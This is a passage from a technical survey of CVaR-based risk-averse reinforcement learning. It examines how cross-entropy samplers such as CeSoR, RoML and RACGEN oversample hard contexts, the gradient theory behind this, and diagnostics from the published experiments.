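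Such a batch causes little error in estimates of the tail alone, because the contexts it misses make up less than 2% of the worst 1%. However, a weighted quantile can be badly wrong if the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, because the batch is then treated as the whole reference distribution although it covers only about 4% of it. The estimated 1% threshold then lies near 3.3 instead of 2.33, and the search moves further outwards when it should stop. Exponential distributions cause less trouble because their weights are bounded. With a mean of 5.61, for example, no weight can exceed 5.61.

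CeSoR clips extreme weights, raising any weight below 1/5 to 1/5 and lowering any weight above 5 to 5. The upper limit makes the variance finite and prevents one odd episode from dominating a batch. It also discards part of the correction, so contexts that the sampler draws far too rarely are underweighted.

The lower limit has a larger effect at small risk levels. Under the ideal sampling distribution, every weight equals the risk level, which was 1% or 5% in the 2022 experiments. Both are below the limit of 0.2, so more weights are clipped as the sampler approaches its ideal. In the exponential example, every context selected after the first refit has a true weight below 0.2. Clipping makes these weights equal, which has the same effect as using no weights, so the mean again goes through 2.61, 6.81, 11.4 and 16.0. Drawing 20% of each batch from the reference stops the growth, but only at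 a mean above 100.

This case is unfavourable because the context is unbounded and alone decides the return. When the context is a choice among five manoeuvres, the sampler cannot drift without limit. In two of the three 2022 benchmarks, the sampler's average return stayed reasonably close to the target.

CeSoR also uses the clipped weights when it updates the policy. With an ideal sampler at a risk level of 1%, the 80 reference episodes include on average 0.8 bad ones, each with weight 1, and the other 320 episodes have a combined weight of 3.2 before clipping. Reference episodes then account for 20% of the update. Clipping raises the combined weight of the others to 64 and reduces the reference share to about 1%.

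A different formula would provide the same ceiling without bias. If $\nu$ is the reference share, the whole batch comes from a mixture of the two distributions, and the weight relative to the mixture is

$$w_{\text{mix}}(C)=\frac{D_{\phi_0}(C)}{\nu\,D_{\phi_0}(C)+(1-\nu)\,D_\phi(C)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\nu}$$

With $\nu=20\%$, no weight can exceed 5, and small weights keep their true values. CeSoR instead gives each reference episode a weight of 1 and every other episode the ordinary ratio.

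### The tail as a worst-case distribution

Greenberg and colleagues note that optimizing CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimization problem, which seeks a policy that does well under every distribution in some set around a nominal one. Here the nominal distribution is the reference, and the set consists of all distributions that make no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the reference does.

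Suppose an adversary can raise each outcome's probability to at most $1/\alpha$ times its reference probability. To minimize the expected return, the adversary raises the probabilities of the lowest-return outcomes to this limit, starting with the worst, until they sum to 1. These outcomes have a total reference probability of $\alpha$, so they form the $\alpha$-tail.

A short proof confirms it. Let $h$ be the factor by which any permitted distribution multiplies the reference probability, and let $h^*$ be the factor for the tail, which is $1/\alpha$ for returns up to the quantile $q$ and 0 above it. Both factors average 1 under the reference, so the difference between the two expected returns is

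$$\mathbb{E}_{h}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{h^*}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_0}\big[(h-h^*)(R-q)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

Both brackets are zero or negative below $q$ and zero or positive above it, so no permitted distribution has a lower average than the tail. This argument assumes continuous returns, but for discrete returns the same adversary reproduces Acerbi and Tasche's careful definition. In the earlier list of ten returns, a risk level of 25% allows each return a probability of at most 0.4. The adversary puts 0.4 on −50, 0.4 on −10 and the remaining 0.2 on 20, for an average of −20.

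An adversary who controls luck as well as contexts can raise the failure rate more than one who controls only contexts. In the earlier example of night and day drives, at a risk level of 25%, an adversary who can make any episode four times as likely raises the failure rate from 1.3% to 5.2%. An adversary who can change only the hour makes every drive a night drive, which raises the rate to 4%. The first case corresponds to ranking episodes and the second to ranking tasks, as discussed earlier.

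### Limits based on KL divergence and on distance

The adversary can be bounded by a cap on the probability ratio or by a cap on the KL divergence from the reference. The $\alpha$-tail has a divergence of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or 4.61 at a risk level of 1%. A KL limit of that size allows the tail, but also much stranger distributions. A one-in-a-million event can have a probability of about 38% under this limit, because the divergence is an average and can stay within the limit even if the ratio is huge in one place. The ratio cap limits the same event to a probability of 0.01%. In the exponential example, the worst distribution within the KL limit is itself exponential, with a mean of 7.64 instead of the tail's 5.61.

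Both limits exclude any context with zero reference probability. This is a drawback if the reference is only a collection of examples, such as 255 objects for a robot to grasp, since it rules out every object outside the collection. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, use the Wasserstein distance instead. It measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels:

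$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{H}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim H}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

Here $H$ ranges over the ways of pairing the probability in $P$ with that in $Q$. Their example uses three groups of objects, with lengths spread evenly over 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 metres. The first group is at Wasserstein distance 1 from the second and 2 from the third. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't show that the second group is nearer.

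Their system, DRAGEN, represents each training environment as a short list of numbers $z_0$ and trains a network to predict the policy's cost $\tilde C$ from such a list. It then searches for a nearby list with a higher predicted cost, by following the gradient of

$$\tilde C(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for distance. A decoder turns the result back into an environment, for example a mug with a smaller opening than any in the data, and the policy trains on the enlarged collection. On a real robot arm, three policies trained this way each lifted at least 95% of 40 common objects, against at most 85% for policies trained without added objects.

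Ren and Majumdar limit how far environments may move but not how improbable they may become. In the exponential example, the tail is at Wasserstein distance 4.605 from the reference. An adversary limited to that distance could shift every context up by 4.605, or move 1% of the probability up by 460. Both give an average context of 5.61, but the second uses contexts that the reference would almost never produce. A distance limit therefore suits problems in which the data provide little information about frequencies and a sensible measure of similarity exists, while the cross-entropy sampler needs credible frequencies.

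### Three ways to use a reference

CeSoR and RoML both keep the reference fixed. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, in *Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions*, let it move. Their algorithm, RACGEN, trains on a curriculum, a sequence of context distributions $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ that begins with easy contexts and approaches the real distribution. Each step solves

$$\min_{\rho_k}\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho_k\,\|\,D_{\phi_0})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\rho_k)\ge\delta,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho_{k-1}\,\|\,\rho_k)\le\varepsilon$$

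where $J$ is the expected return. The curriculum thus moves as near to the real distribution as it can while the agent still performs acceptably and no single step is too large. A cross-entropy sampler then takes the current $\rho_k$ as its reference and oversamples the bad contexts within it.

| | CeSoR | RoML | RACGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | fixed | fixed | current stage of the curriculum |
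| Share of batch from the reference | 20% by default, up to 50% | none by default, 20% in the robot experiments | a set number of episodes from the curriculum |
| Threshold | quantile of the reference episodes | weighted quantile of the whole batch | quantile of the curriculum episodes |
| Weights in the sampler's refit | yes, clipped | yes | yes |
| Weights in the policy update | yes, clipped | no | no |

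The difference in the last row affects what the agent learns to do well. CeSoR uses weights to target the CVaR of the reference, whatever the sampler draws. RoML passes its tasks to the training algorithm unweighted, so the policy trains for the average return under the sampling distribution. If that distribution matched the tail exactly, all the weights would be equal, and leaving them out would only change the scale of the update. A fitted distribution matches less well. In the exponential example, its average context is the same as the tail's, but 56% of its draws fall outside the worst 1%, and a quarter lie beyond 7.7, where its density exceeds the cap of 100 times the reference density. However, training without weights lets every task in the batch contribute to learning and prevents extreme weights from disturbing the update.

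RACGEN searches for the worst contexts at the current stage of its curriculum. In its simulated lunar lander, the curriculum begins with Mars-like gravity and no wind, while the real distribution centres on stronger gravity and moderate wind. Early in training, the sampler therefore searches for bad cases among mild conditions. This avoids giving an untrained agent conditions in which it can learn nothing, and in both benchmarks RACGEN ended with better overall returns than a version with a fixed reference. But the sampler targets the worst cases of the real distribution only once the curriculum reaches that distribution. If the agent never meets the performance requirement there, both the curriculum and the search for bad contexts stop short.

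### When the reference is wrong

RoML, like the other two, requires a known distribution of tasks, and Greenberg and colleagues list this as a limitation. Few engineers know exactly how often a road is icy, for example. An error in the distribution has different consequences for training than for estimation.

For training, the ratio cap provides a margin for error in the reference distribution. A CVaR at the 1% level is a lower bound on the average return under any distribution that makes no context more than 100 times as frequent as the reference does. A policy with an acceptable CVaR at that level therefore still has an acceptable average return if ice turns out to be ten times as common as assumed. The margin is smaller for the tail. If real frequencies may be up to five times the assumed ones and the user cares about the worst 5% of cases, the risk level has to be 1%, which is 5% divided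 by five.

Errors in the reference distribution carry over to the estimated failure rate. If the car in the earlier example does 40% of its driving at night instead of 25%, it fails in 1.84% of drives instead of 1.3%, and running more simulations under the old assumption will not reveal the difference. The tester can correct the estimate without new runs by recalculating the weights with the new reference probabilities. If half of the simulated drives took place at night, the weights become 0.8 for night drives and 1.2 for day drives.

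Errors in the shape of the reference distribution are harder to allow for. Koprulu and colleagues study the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a Gaussian near its centre but has much heavier tails. About 20% of Cauchy draws fall more than three scale units from the centre, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian whose standard deviation equals that unit. If an engineer assumes the Gaussian but the real distribution is Cauchy, the true density is more than 100 times the assumed one beyond about four units, where roughly 16% of real contexts lie. A risk level of 1% does not cover such an error, and because the ratio keeps growing with distance, neither does any smaller level. In one of Koprulu and colleagues' two benchmarks, where the real distribution was Cauchy, RACGEN earned lower returns with Gaussians than with the correct family.

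## What is proved about training on the worst contexts

The argument for oversampling bad contexts during training relies on a few theorems about gradients. Most of them assume an ideal sampler or exact measurements, and both CeSoR and RoML depart from those assumptions.

### The gradient of CVaR

A policy gradient method plays a batch of $N$ episodes and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the actions of good episodes become more likely. For the average return, it estimates the direction of change as

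$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-b)\,S_i,\qquad S_i=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $S_i$ is the direction that makes the actions of episode $i$ more probable. The baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the return to reduce noise. Because $S_i$ averages to zero, any baseline chosen independently of the actions leaves the estimate correct on average. Modern algorithms use the return predicted by a second network, the critic, as the baseline.

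Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding formula for CVaR:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le\hat q\}\,(R_i-\hat q)\,S_i$$

where $\hat q$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the returns in the batch. Only the worst $\alpha$ fraction of episodes enters the sum, and the best of these sets $\hat q$, so its own term is zero. The factor $R_i-\hat q$ is never positive. The update therefore discourages what the agent did in its worst episodes and never directly reinforces what it did in its best ones.

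The baseline must now be the quantile. Changing the policy changes how many episodes fall below the old quantile, so the quantile moves too, and subtracting it accounts for that movement. Suppose an agent takes a risky route half the time, with returns spread evenly between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes a safe route with returns between 2 and 3. The worst 10% of episodes are risky ones with returns below 0.2. Taking the risky route more often lowers the CVaR, and the formula gives the correct slope of −0.2 with respect to the probability of taking that route. With a baseline of zero, the formula gives +0.2, and the agent learns to take the risky route more often.

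In practice $\hat q$ is an estimate, which biases the gradient. Tamar and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$.

### What exact tail sampling would save

In 2022 Greenberg and colleagues proved that drawing episodes from the exact tail cuts the variance of this gradient by at least a factor of $\alpha$. Let $H$ be the contribution of one ordinary episode, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{R\le q\}(R-q)S$, and let $G$ be the true gradient, which is the average of $H$. Under the ideal distribution $g^*$ every episode has weight $\alpha$, so its contribution is $\alpha H$. Then

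$$\mathrm{Var}_{g^*}(\alpha H)=\mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\alpha^2H^2]-G^2=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi_0}[H^2]-G^2\le\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_{\phi_0}(H)$$

The second equality holds because $g^*$ makes tail episodes $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the reference does, which cancels one of the two factors of $\alpha$. The inequality holds because $G^2$ is at least $\alpha G^2$. At a risk level of 1%, 400 episodes from the tail are worth at least 40,000 ordinary ones.

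The proof assumes that the sampler uses the exact quantile and draws exactly from the tail. Neither assumption holds in practice, so Greenberg and colleagues expect a smaller gain. In the exponential example, if $S$ averages zero and has the same spread in every context, the fitted distribution with mean 5.61 reduces the variance about 47-fold instead of 100-fold.

That example is favourable because the context alone decides the return. In the night and day drives, chance matters too. If every failure contributes equally there, sampling 77% of drives at night does not reduce the gradient's variance, just as it did not make the estimated failure rate more precise.

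### Blindness to success

A worse problem arises when many episodes end with the same low score. Suppose the risk level is 5% and a quarter of an agent's episodes run out of time, all receiving the lowest possible return. The 5% quantile then equals that return. Episodes above it have an indicator of zero, and episodes at it have $R_i-\hat q=0$, so the whole gradient vanishes, however well the other episodes went. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", and later sections describe a maze in which it stops an agent from learning the safe route.

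They also bound the chance of escape. Let $\beta$ here be the width of the flat tail, meaning the fraction of episodes that share the lowest return, and not the selection fraction. If $\beta>\alpha$, the probability that the gradient method sees past the flat tail at any point in $n$ training steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

The method can get a nonzero gradient only from a batch in which fewer than $\alpha N$ episodes land in the flat tail, although $\beta N$ do so on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, limits the probability of drawing such a batch. Any other batch gives a zero gradient and leaves the policy unchanged, so the probability is the same for the next batch. Summing the bound over the $n$ steps gives the formula.

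With $n=10^6$, $N=400$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.25$, the exponent is $-2\times400\times0.04=-32$, and the bound is about $1.3\times10^{-8}$. The method would need fewer than 20 episodes in the flat tail, where it expects 100. The bound weakens quickly for narrower tails:

| Width of the flat tail | Bound for one batch | Bound for a million batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | none |
| 15% | 0.0003 | none |
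| 20% | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | 1.5% |
| 25% | $1.3\times10^{-14}$ | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ |

"None" means that the formula gives a value above 1, which places no limit on a probability. The true probability of escape is much lower than the bound. With a flat tail of 10%, the binomial distribution gives an escape in about one batch in 10,000, so a run of a few hundred steps would probably stay stuck. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the share of episodes in the flat tail varies less.

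Tamar and colleagues considered discrete rewards and thought the issue mattered little in practice, since adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to the return restores the assumptions of their theory. But the gradient this creates is as small as the noise. If the noise ranges from 0 to 0.01, shrinking the flat tail from 25% to 24% of episodes raises the 5% CVaR by about 0.00004. Their own test on a version of Tetris with discrete scores ran without trouble, but they started from a policy that ordinary training had already improved, which may explain why no flat tail interfered.

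### Starting with a softer risk level

CeSoR's answer is the soft-risk schedule. At step $m$ of $M$, the policy update uses the risk level

$$\alpha_m=\max\left(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of training over which the level falls, 80% by default. For a target of 5% and 250 steps, the update uses the worst 52.5% of episodes at step 100 and reaches 5% at step 200. While $\alpha_m$ exceeds the width of the flat tail, some better episodes enter the sum and the gradient need not vanish. The schedule is a heuristic with no guarantee. If the agent still has a wide flat tail when the level drops below its width, the blindness returns.

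Early in training, the schedule also makes the agent optimize average returns, which can favour risky behaviour. Greenberg and colleagues argue that the sampler compensates by supplying bad contexts while the optimizer still uses good outcomes. But exact importance weights cancel the oversampling on average, so at a soft risk level of 100% the expected update is the same as it would be without the sampler. Any extra caution must come from clipping the weights, which leaves bad contexts overweighted, or from chance variation in finite batches.

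Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, object that a policy trained first for the average may get stuck there if the safest policy is very different. Their method keeps every episode but replaces its return with $\min(R,C)$ for some cap $C$. If $C$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the best possible CVaR policy $\pi^*$, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\min(R,C)]\le\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)+(1-\alpha)\,C\le\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)+(1-\alpha)\,C$$

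The worst $\alpha$ fraction of episodes contributes at most the first term, and the rest cannot exceed the cap. The policy $\pi^*$ reaches the upper limit, so any policy with the highest average capped return also has the highest CVaR. Since $C$ is unknown in advance, Mead and colleagues make the cap track the current policy's quantile. This brings back the flat tail, because a cap at the lowest return gives every episode the same capped return. They therefore set a minimum for the cap, slightly above the return of a policy that does nothing.

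Researchers are still working on the discarded data, the blindness and the vanishing gradient. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below $\alpha$, and an agent can learn these quantiles step by step from every episode. Luo and Delage (2026) therefore add a quantile term to the usual gradient in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. Neither this method nor return capping requires anyone to choose the context.

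### Conditions for convergence

Tamar and colleagues prove that training with the CVaR gradient converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The proof requires returns that are continuous and vary smoothly with the policy. The step sizes $\epsilon_i$ must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The sum of the gradient estimates' biases, each multiplied by its step size, must also be finite.

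The last condition requires the batch size to grow without limit. If $\epsilon_i=1/i$ and the batch size is constant, the bias need not shrink, and the sum of a constant times $1/i$ is infinite. Tamar and colleagues suggest batches of $(\ln i)^4$ episodes. The bias is then of order $1/(\ln i)^2$, and the sum of $1/(i(\ln i)^2)$ is finite. The batches grow slowly, from about 930 episodes at step 250 to 1,490 at step 500.

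In 2022 Greenberg and colleagues extended the theorem to CeSoR. Their version keeps the same conditions and also requires every sampling distribution to have the same support as the reference. It applies to the final phase of training, when the soft-risk schedule has reached its target. CeSoR estimates the quantile from only a fixed share of each batch, but this does not change the rate at which the bias shrinks.

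The theorem holds for any sampler with the same support as the reference distribution, including one that never moves from that distribution, so it is not evidence that oversampling speeds up learning. The proof uses exact weights, while the experiments clipped them and kept the batch at 400. Equal support makes every weight finite, but their variance can still be infinite, as the Gaussian example showed. The theorem also assumes continuous returns, which excludes the environments where blindness to success occurs.

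For CVaR over tasks, *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports convergence, assuming that the objective is bounded and keeps improving. Convergence follows almost directly from this assumption, because a bounded quantity that never gets worse must level off. The result does not establish that the objective levels off at the best policy.

### When the tail consists of tasks

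The baseline problem disappears if the user ranks tasks by their average return instead of ranking single episodes. Greenberg and colleagues proved this in 2023. Let $V_z$ be the policy's average return in task $z$, and $q_\alpha(V)$ the $\alpha$-quantile of these averages over all tasks. If returns are continuous and $V_z$ varies continuously from task to task, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(V)=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,S\;\middle|\;V_z\le q_\alpha(V)\right]$$

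for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the policy's parameters.

As the policy changes, some tasks enter the tail and others leave it. The policy cannot change how often each task occurs, so the tasks that enter have the same total probability as those that leave. All of these tasks have average returns at the threshold, so exchanging them does not change the CVaR to first order. The CVaR therefore changes, to first order, only through the average return on each tail task. The gradient of that return is an ordinary policy gradient, in which the baseline cancels.

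Suppose the agent chooses between the same two routes in a task that belongs to the tail. All its episodes in that task now count, including the successful ones. The risky route averages 0.5 and the safe route 2.5, so the slope with respect to the probability of the risky route is $(0.5-b)-(2.5-b)=-2$ for every $b$. Algorithms that rely on a critic can therefore optimize this objective, whereas a critic biases the CVaR gradient for single episodes.

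The theorem directly supports CVaR-ML, a simpler algorithm from the same work. CVaR-ML draws tasks from the reference distribution, averages several runs in each, and passes only the runs from the worst $\alpha$ fraction of tasks to an existing training algorithm. But the theorem assumes that tasks are selected by their true averages, and the experiments used only one run per task. With one run per task, selecting the worst tasks is the same as selecting the lowest-scoring runs, so the choice of baseline matters again.

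For example, suppose all tasks are identical. One action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, another always returns 4, and the agent uses each half the time. The worst 5% of runs all use the first action and return 0. If the critic predicts about 4.5, the update discourages the first action, even though its average return of 5 is higher than the other action's in every task. In CVaR-ML, a run covers a few consecutive episodes in the same task, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it.

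### Training without weights

RoML avoids this bias because it trains on every task in the batch, regardless of their returns. The sampler selects the tasks before the agent acts, so luck does not affect which runs enter the policy update, and no choice of baseline adds bias. This follows from standard policy-gradient theory, but the gradient is that of the average return under the sampling distribution, not of the CVaR.

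*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) works out when a shifted training distribution changes the best policy. The shift does no harm if the agent's observations so far reveal the hidden condition and training covers every condition that can occur, because the agent then learns the right response to each condition regardless of how often it comes up. If the condition stays hidden, the agent has to act on how likely each condition is, and the shifted training teaches it the wrong probabilities. In the paper's example, a car that has practised too often on invisible ice drives slowly in fair weather.

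A user of CVaR wants some of this caution, since the best CVaR policy is the one that does best on the tail. But the sampler can make the agent too cautious. Suppose ice occurs in 0.1% of drives, and driving fast earns 10 on dry roads and −100 on ice, while driving slowly always earns 5. At a risk level of 5%, ice makes up 2% of the tail, so driving fast is better, with a CVaR of 7.8 compared with 5 for driving slowly. If the sampler puts ice in 10% of the training tasks, driving fast earns an average of −1 in training and the agent learns to drive slowly. Importance weights in the policy update would correct this.

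Jiang and colleagues propose another correction. Their method still chooses difficult environments, but for each simulated step it draws the hidden condition according to its real probability, given what the agent has observed. This requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

### Luck and difficulty

RoML's sampler selects tasks by return, using a single run of each task. In 2023 Greenberg and colleagues proved a second variance result, again a reduction by a factor of $\alpha$, for a sampler that draws only from the true tail of tasks. They assume that a task's measured return equals its true average, so every run in a tail task falls below the threshold. In practice, a run sometimes goes well on a hard task or badly on an easy one.

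How often luck misleads the sampler depends on how much it changes the result of a run. If the true task averages follow a Gaussian distribution and luck adds Gaussian noise with the same spread, only about 40% of the tasks that look like the worst 5% after one run belong there. Averaging ten runs per task raises the share to about 75%.

The sampler can tolerate much of this noise because it fits a distribution to many tasks at once, which partly cancels random errors. In the Gaussian example, the selected tasks are still 1.46 standard deviations worse than average, compared with 2.06 for the true tail. Greenberg and colleagues therefore argue that RoML does not need repeated runs.

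Errors do not cancel when returns vary more on some tasks than on others. Suppose returns are Gaussian, with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 for foggy drives, and an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30 for icy ones. If the threshold is 20, about 16% of icy drives fall below it but only 0.003% of foggy ones. A sampler that relies on single runs will favour ice in every batch, although fog has the lower average. Favouring ice is right if the goal is to prevent individual bad drives, but wrong for the objective in RoML's theorem, which ranks tasks by their averages.

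Wen and colleagues bound the error of a model that learns task difficulty from the last batch and applies its predictions after the next policy update. One part of the bound shrinks as the batch grows. The other part, $L\eta G$, comes from the delay between measuring a task and training on it, and does not depend on the number of runs. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ limits the size of the gradient, and $L$ limits how fast a task's difficulty can change with the policy. The same limit on the change in difficulty applies to RoML, which fits its sampler to returns earned before the latest update, so only smaller policy steps or a forecast of the change can reduce the error from this delay.

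## Direct measurements of the sampler

The variance theorems assume a sampler that draws exactly from the tail. Greenberg and colleagues checked how close a real sampler comes by comparing the mean return of its episodes with the CVaR under the reference distribution. The CVaR is by definition the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns, so the two are equal if the sampler reproduces that tail. The agent's final score is a less direct test because it also depends on the training algorithm.

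### A test without an agent

The first test, from 2022, used no agent or environment. The context $C$ was a number between 0 and 1, and the return was $C$ itself, so low values were bad. The parametric family was

$$C\sim\mathrm{Beta}(2\phi,\;2-2\phi)$$

whose mean is $\phi$. At $\phi_0=0.5$ this is the uniform distribution, which served as the reference. The risk level was 10%, so the target was the uniform distribution between 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.05. Each of the ten steps used 1,000 samples, 20% of them from the reference, and the selection fraction was 50%.

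The sample mean reached 0.05 within two iterations and stayed near that value. With very large batches and exact weights, the mean would go from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.11 and then 0.05, which takes three refits. The difference between two and three may come from how iterations are counted. Some fluctuation in the mean is unavoidable, because a threshold estimated from 200 reference samples is typically off by about 0.02, which shifts the mean by 0.01.

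In the earlier exponential example, the search stalled at a selection fraction of 50% because only 44% of the fitted distribution lay in the tail. Here, 86% of the fitted distribution lies in the target range, so the search can finish.

However, no member of this family equals the target, since every beta distribution covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. The test also set $\phi$ to the average of the selected contexts, so the sampler's mean was bound to match the target's if the weights and the threshold worked, but the rest of the distribution can still differ greatly from the target. The table compares the target with two members of the family, one with the same mean and one with the smallest KL divergence from the target.

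| | Target | Same mean | Smallest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Share below 0.001 | 1% | 55% | 12% |
| Share below 0.01 | 10% | 69% | 26% |
| Share below 0.1 | 100% | 86% | 56% |
| KL divergence from the target | 0 | 1.59 | 1.02 |

The sampler with the correct mean takes more than half of its draws from the worst thousandth of contexts, and a few draws from outside the tail raise its average to 0.05. The distribution that is optimal under the cross-entropy method's own criterion is closer to the target in KL divergence, but it would fail a test based on the mean.

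### Tracking the tail during training

At each training step, Greenberg and colleagues compared the mean return of the sampler's episodes with the mean and the CVaR under the reference.

In the driving experiment, where the risk level was 1%, the sample mean stayed reasonably close to the CVaR for most of training. The sampler did this by making the leading car turn and brake hard more often. In the maze, the sample mean reached the CVaR quickly, but the sampler drifted back to the reference once the agent avoided the guard.

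On a plot of returns, this drift looks the same as a failed sampler, because in both cases the sample mean lies near the reference mean. The two cases differ in whether the context still affects the outcome. Even a perfect choice of contexts may leave a gap between the sample and the tail if outcomes also depend on chance. In the earlier example of night and day drives, the ideal share of night drives gives a failure rate of only 3.2%, whereas the tail consists entirely of failures.

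Tracking was poor in the third experiment, in which an agent allocates servers to handle user requests. A sudden peak in demand occurs on average once in 72 one-hour episodes, but the sampler can change this frequency. The risk level was again 1%, so the sampler should produce episodes with one peak each. But the number of peaks follows a binomial distribution, so no frequency can give nearly every episode exactly one peak. With an average of one peak per episode, about 37% of episodes have none, 37% have one and 26% have several.

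The agent's CVaR still improved in that experiment, so the sampler can help without close tracking. Greenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that CeSoR tolerates a poorly chosen family of distributions.

The 2023 plots for RoML are similar. Greenberg and colleagues report that in most environments the sample mean moved well away from the reference mean towards the CVaR for at least part of training. In some environments it moved late, because hard and easy tasks gave different returns only after the agent had learned a basic policy. The plots estimate the reference values from the sampler's own episodes, using importance weights. If a batch has no episodes from a bad region, the estimated CVaR doesn't account for that region either, and the two curves can agree while both are wrong.

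### Sensitivity to the selection fraction

Greenberg and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiments with selection fractions from 5% to 30%. In the maze and driving experiments, the sample mean matched the CVaR at every fraction, and the trained agents earned similar returns. The researchers had expected the fraction to matter little, because even a large one moves the sampler towards the tail in a few rounds, and later refits can correct an earlier noisy one.

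Server allocation was more sensitive, and the sampler failed at 30%. The failure was easy to notice because the sampler's mean return stayed at the reference mean.

A rough calculation reproduces this failure. It assumes that every episode with a peak scores lower than every episode without one, and it ignores noise and the shorter episodes used early in training. A one-hour episode has a 1.4% chance of containing a peak, and in this experiment half of each batch came from the reference. At a selection fraction of 30%, the first refit raises the share of peak episodes among the sampler's draws to 4.6%. The next batch contains more peaks, but the importance weights scale them back to their ordinary frequency. Episodes without a peak still make up most of the 120 selected, so the sampler's share of peak episodes settles near 5%.

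At a selection fraction of 10%, the first refit raises the share to 14% and the second to more than a third. After that, only episodes with peaks are bad enough to be selected. The sampler stalls when the selection fraction exceeds a threshold somewhere between 15% and 20%, depending on how the weights are clipped. The default of 20% is therefore risky for events this rare.

### Effective sample size

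A sampler can fill a batch with bad episodes and still provide little information if a few of them carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted, independent samples that would give an estimate with the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten episodes with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has weight 5 and the other nine have weight 0.2, the weights add up to 6.8 and their squares to 25.36, so the effective sample size is $6.8^2/25.36$, or about 1.8.

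Greenberg and colleagues recorded the plain and effective numbers of episodes that contributed to each policy update, counting only returns strictly below the threshold. In the maze, the count for the standard CVaR method fell to zero after about ten steps because of blindness to success. CeSoR still used more than a fraction $\alpha$ of each batch in the last fifth of training. The soft-risk schedule had ended by then, so that part of the gain must come from the sampler.

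The effective sample size also depends on clipping. In the exponential example, with a risk level of 1% and a fitted mean of 5.61, about 141 of the sampler's 320 episodes lie in the tail. If one of the 80 reference episodes does too, its exact weight is 1, while the weights of the 141 sampler episodes average 0.023, and the effective sample size is about 14. Raising all the small weights to 0.2, as CeSoR does, increases it to about 128. The episodes are the same in both cases, but clipping biases the estimate, so a larger effective sample size can come with a larger bias. The formula also doesn't account for contexts missing from the batch.

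### Which conditions the sampler changes

Returns show how hard the sampled contexts are, but the fitted parameters are needed to see which conditions the sampler has changed. In 2023 Greenberg and colleagues examined these parameters in three environments with a simulated running robot. Each environment had a different set of ten adjustable properties, chosen at random from quantities such as mass, friction and inertia. Each task multiplied every property by its own factor, between about 0.71 and 1.41. The sampler used a separate beta distribution for each property, and it mostly changed the distributions of properties with a large effect on the return.

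If a property does not affect the return, its average among the selected tasks is the same as in the reference, apart from noise, and its distribution does not shift. The sampler therefore does not need to search every combination of ten properties.

A simpler experiment offers a better check, because it is hard to say independently which properties of the robot should matter. A model had to fit a sine curve from ten points, and the task was defined by the curve's amplitude, frequency and phase. The sampler immediately favoured high amplitudes, raised the frequency slightly and did not change the phase. The preference for high amplitudes is expected, because doubling both the curve and the model's error quadruples the squared error.

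However, a condition can be dangerous even if its parameter doesn't change. Each beta distribution in these experiments has only one adjustable parameter, its mean. If very low and very high friction are equally dangerous, the average friction of the selected tasks is in the middle of the range, and the parameter stays at 0.5.

### Comparison with a fixed list of hard tasks

Greenberg and colleagues also replaced RoML's sampler with the fixed list of five hard tasks described earlier. The table gives the CVaR of the return over the worst 5% of test tasks, with standard deviations over 30 training runs. According to the instructions for its code on GitHub, RoML alters the sampling only during training, so the test tasks follow the reference distribution.

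| Adjustable properties of the robot | Ordinary sampling | Fixed list | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three body properties | 835 ± 30 | 839 ± 20 | 935 ± 17 |
| Ten properties, first set | 1126 ± 6 | 1056 ± 34 | 1227 ± 13 |
| Ten properties, second set | 1536 ± 39 | 1340 ± 57 | 1697 ± 24 |
| Ten properties, third set | 988 ± 13 | 978 ± 12 | 999 ± 20 |

RoML has a clear lead in the first three rows. In the last, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

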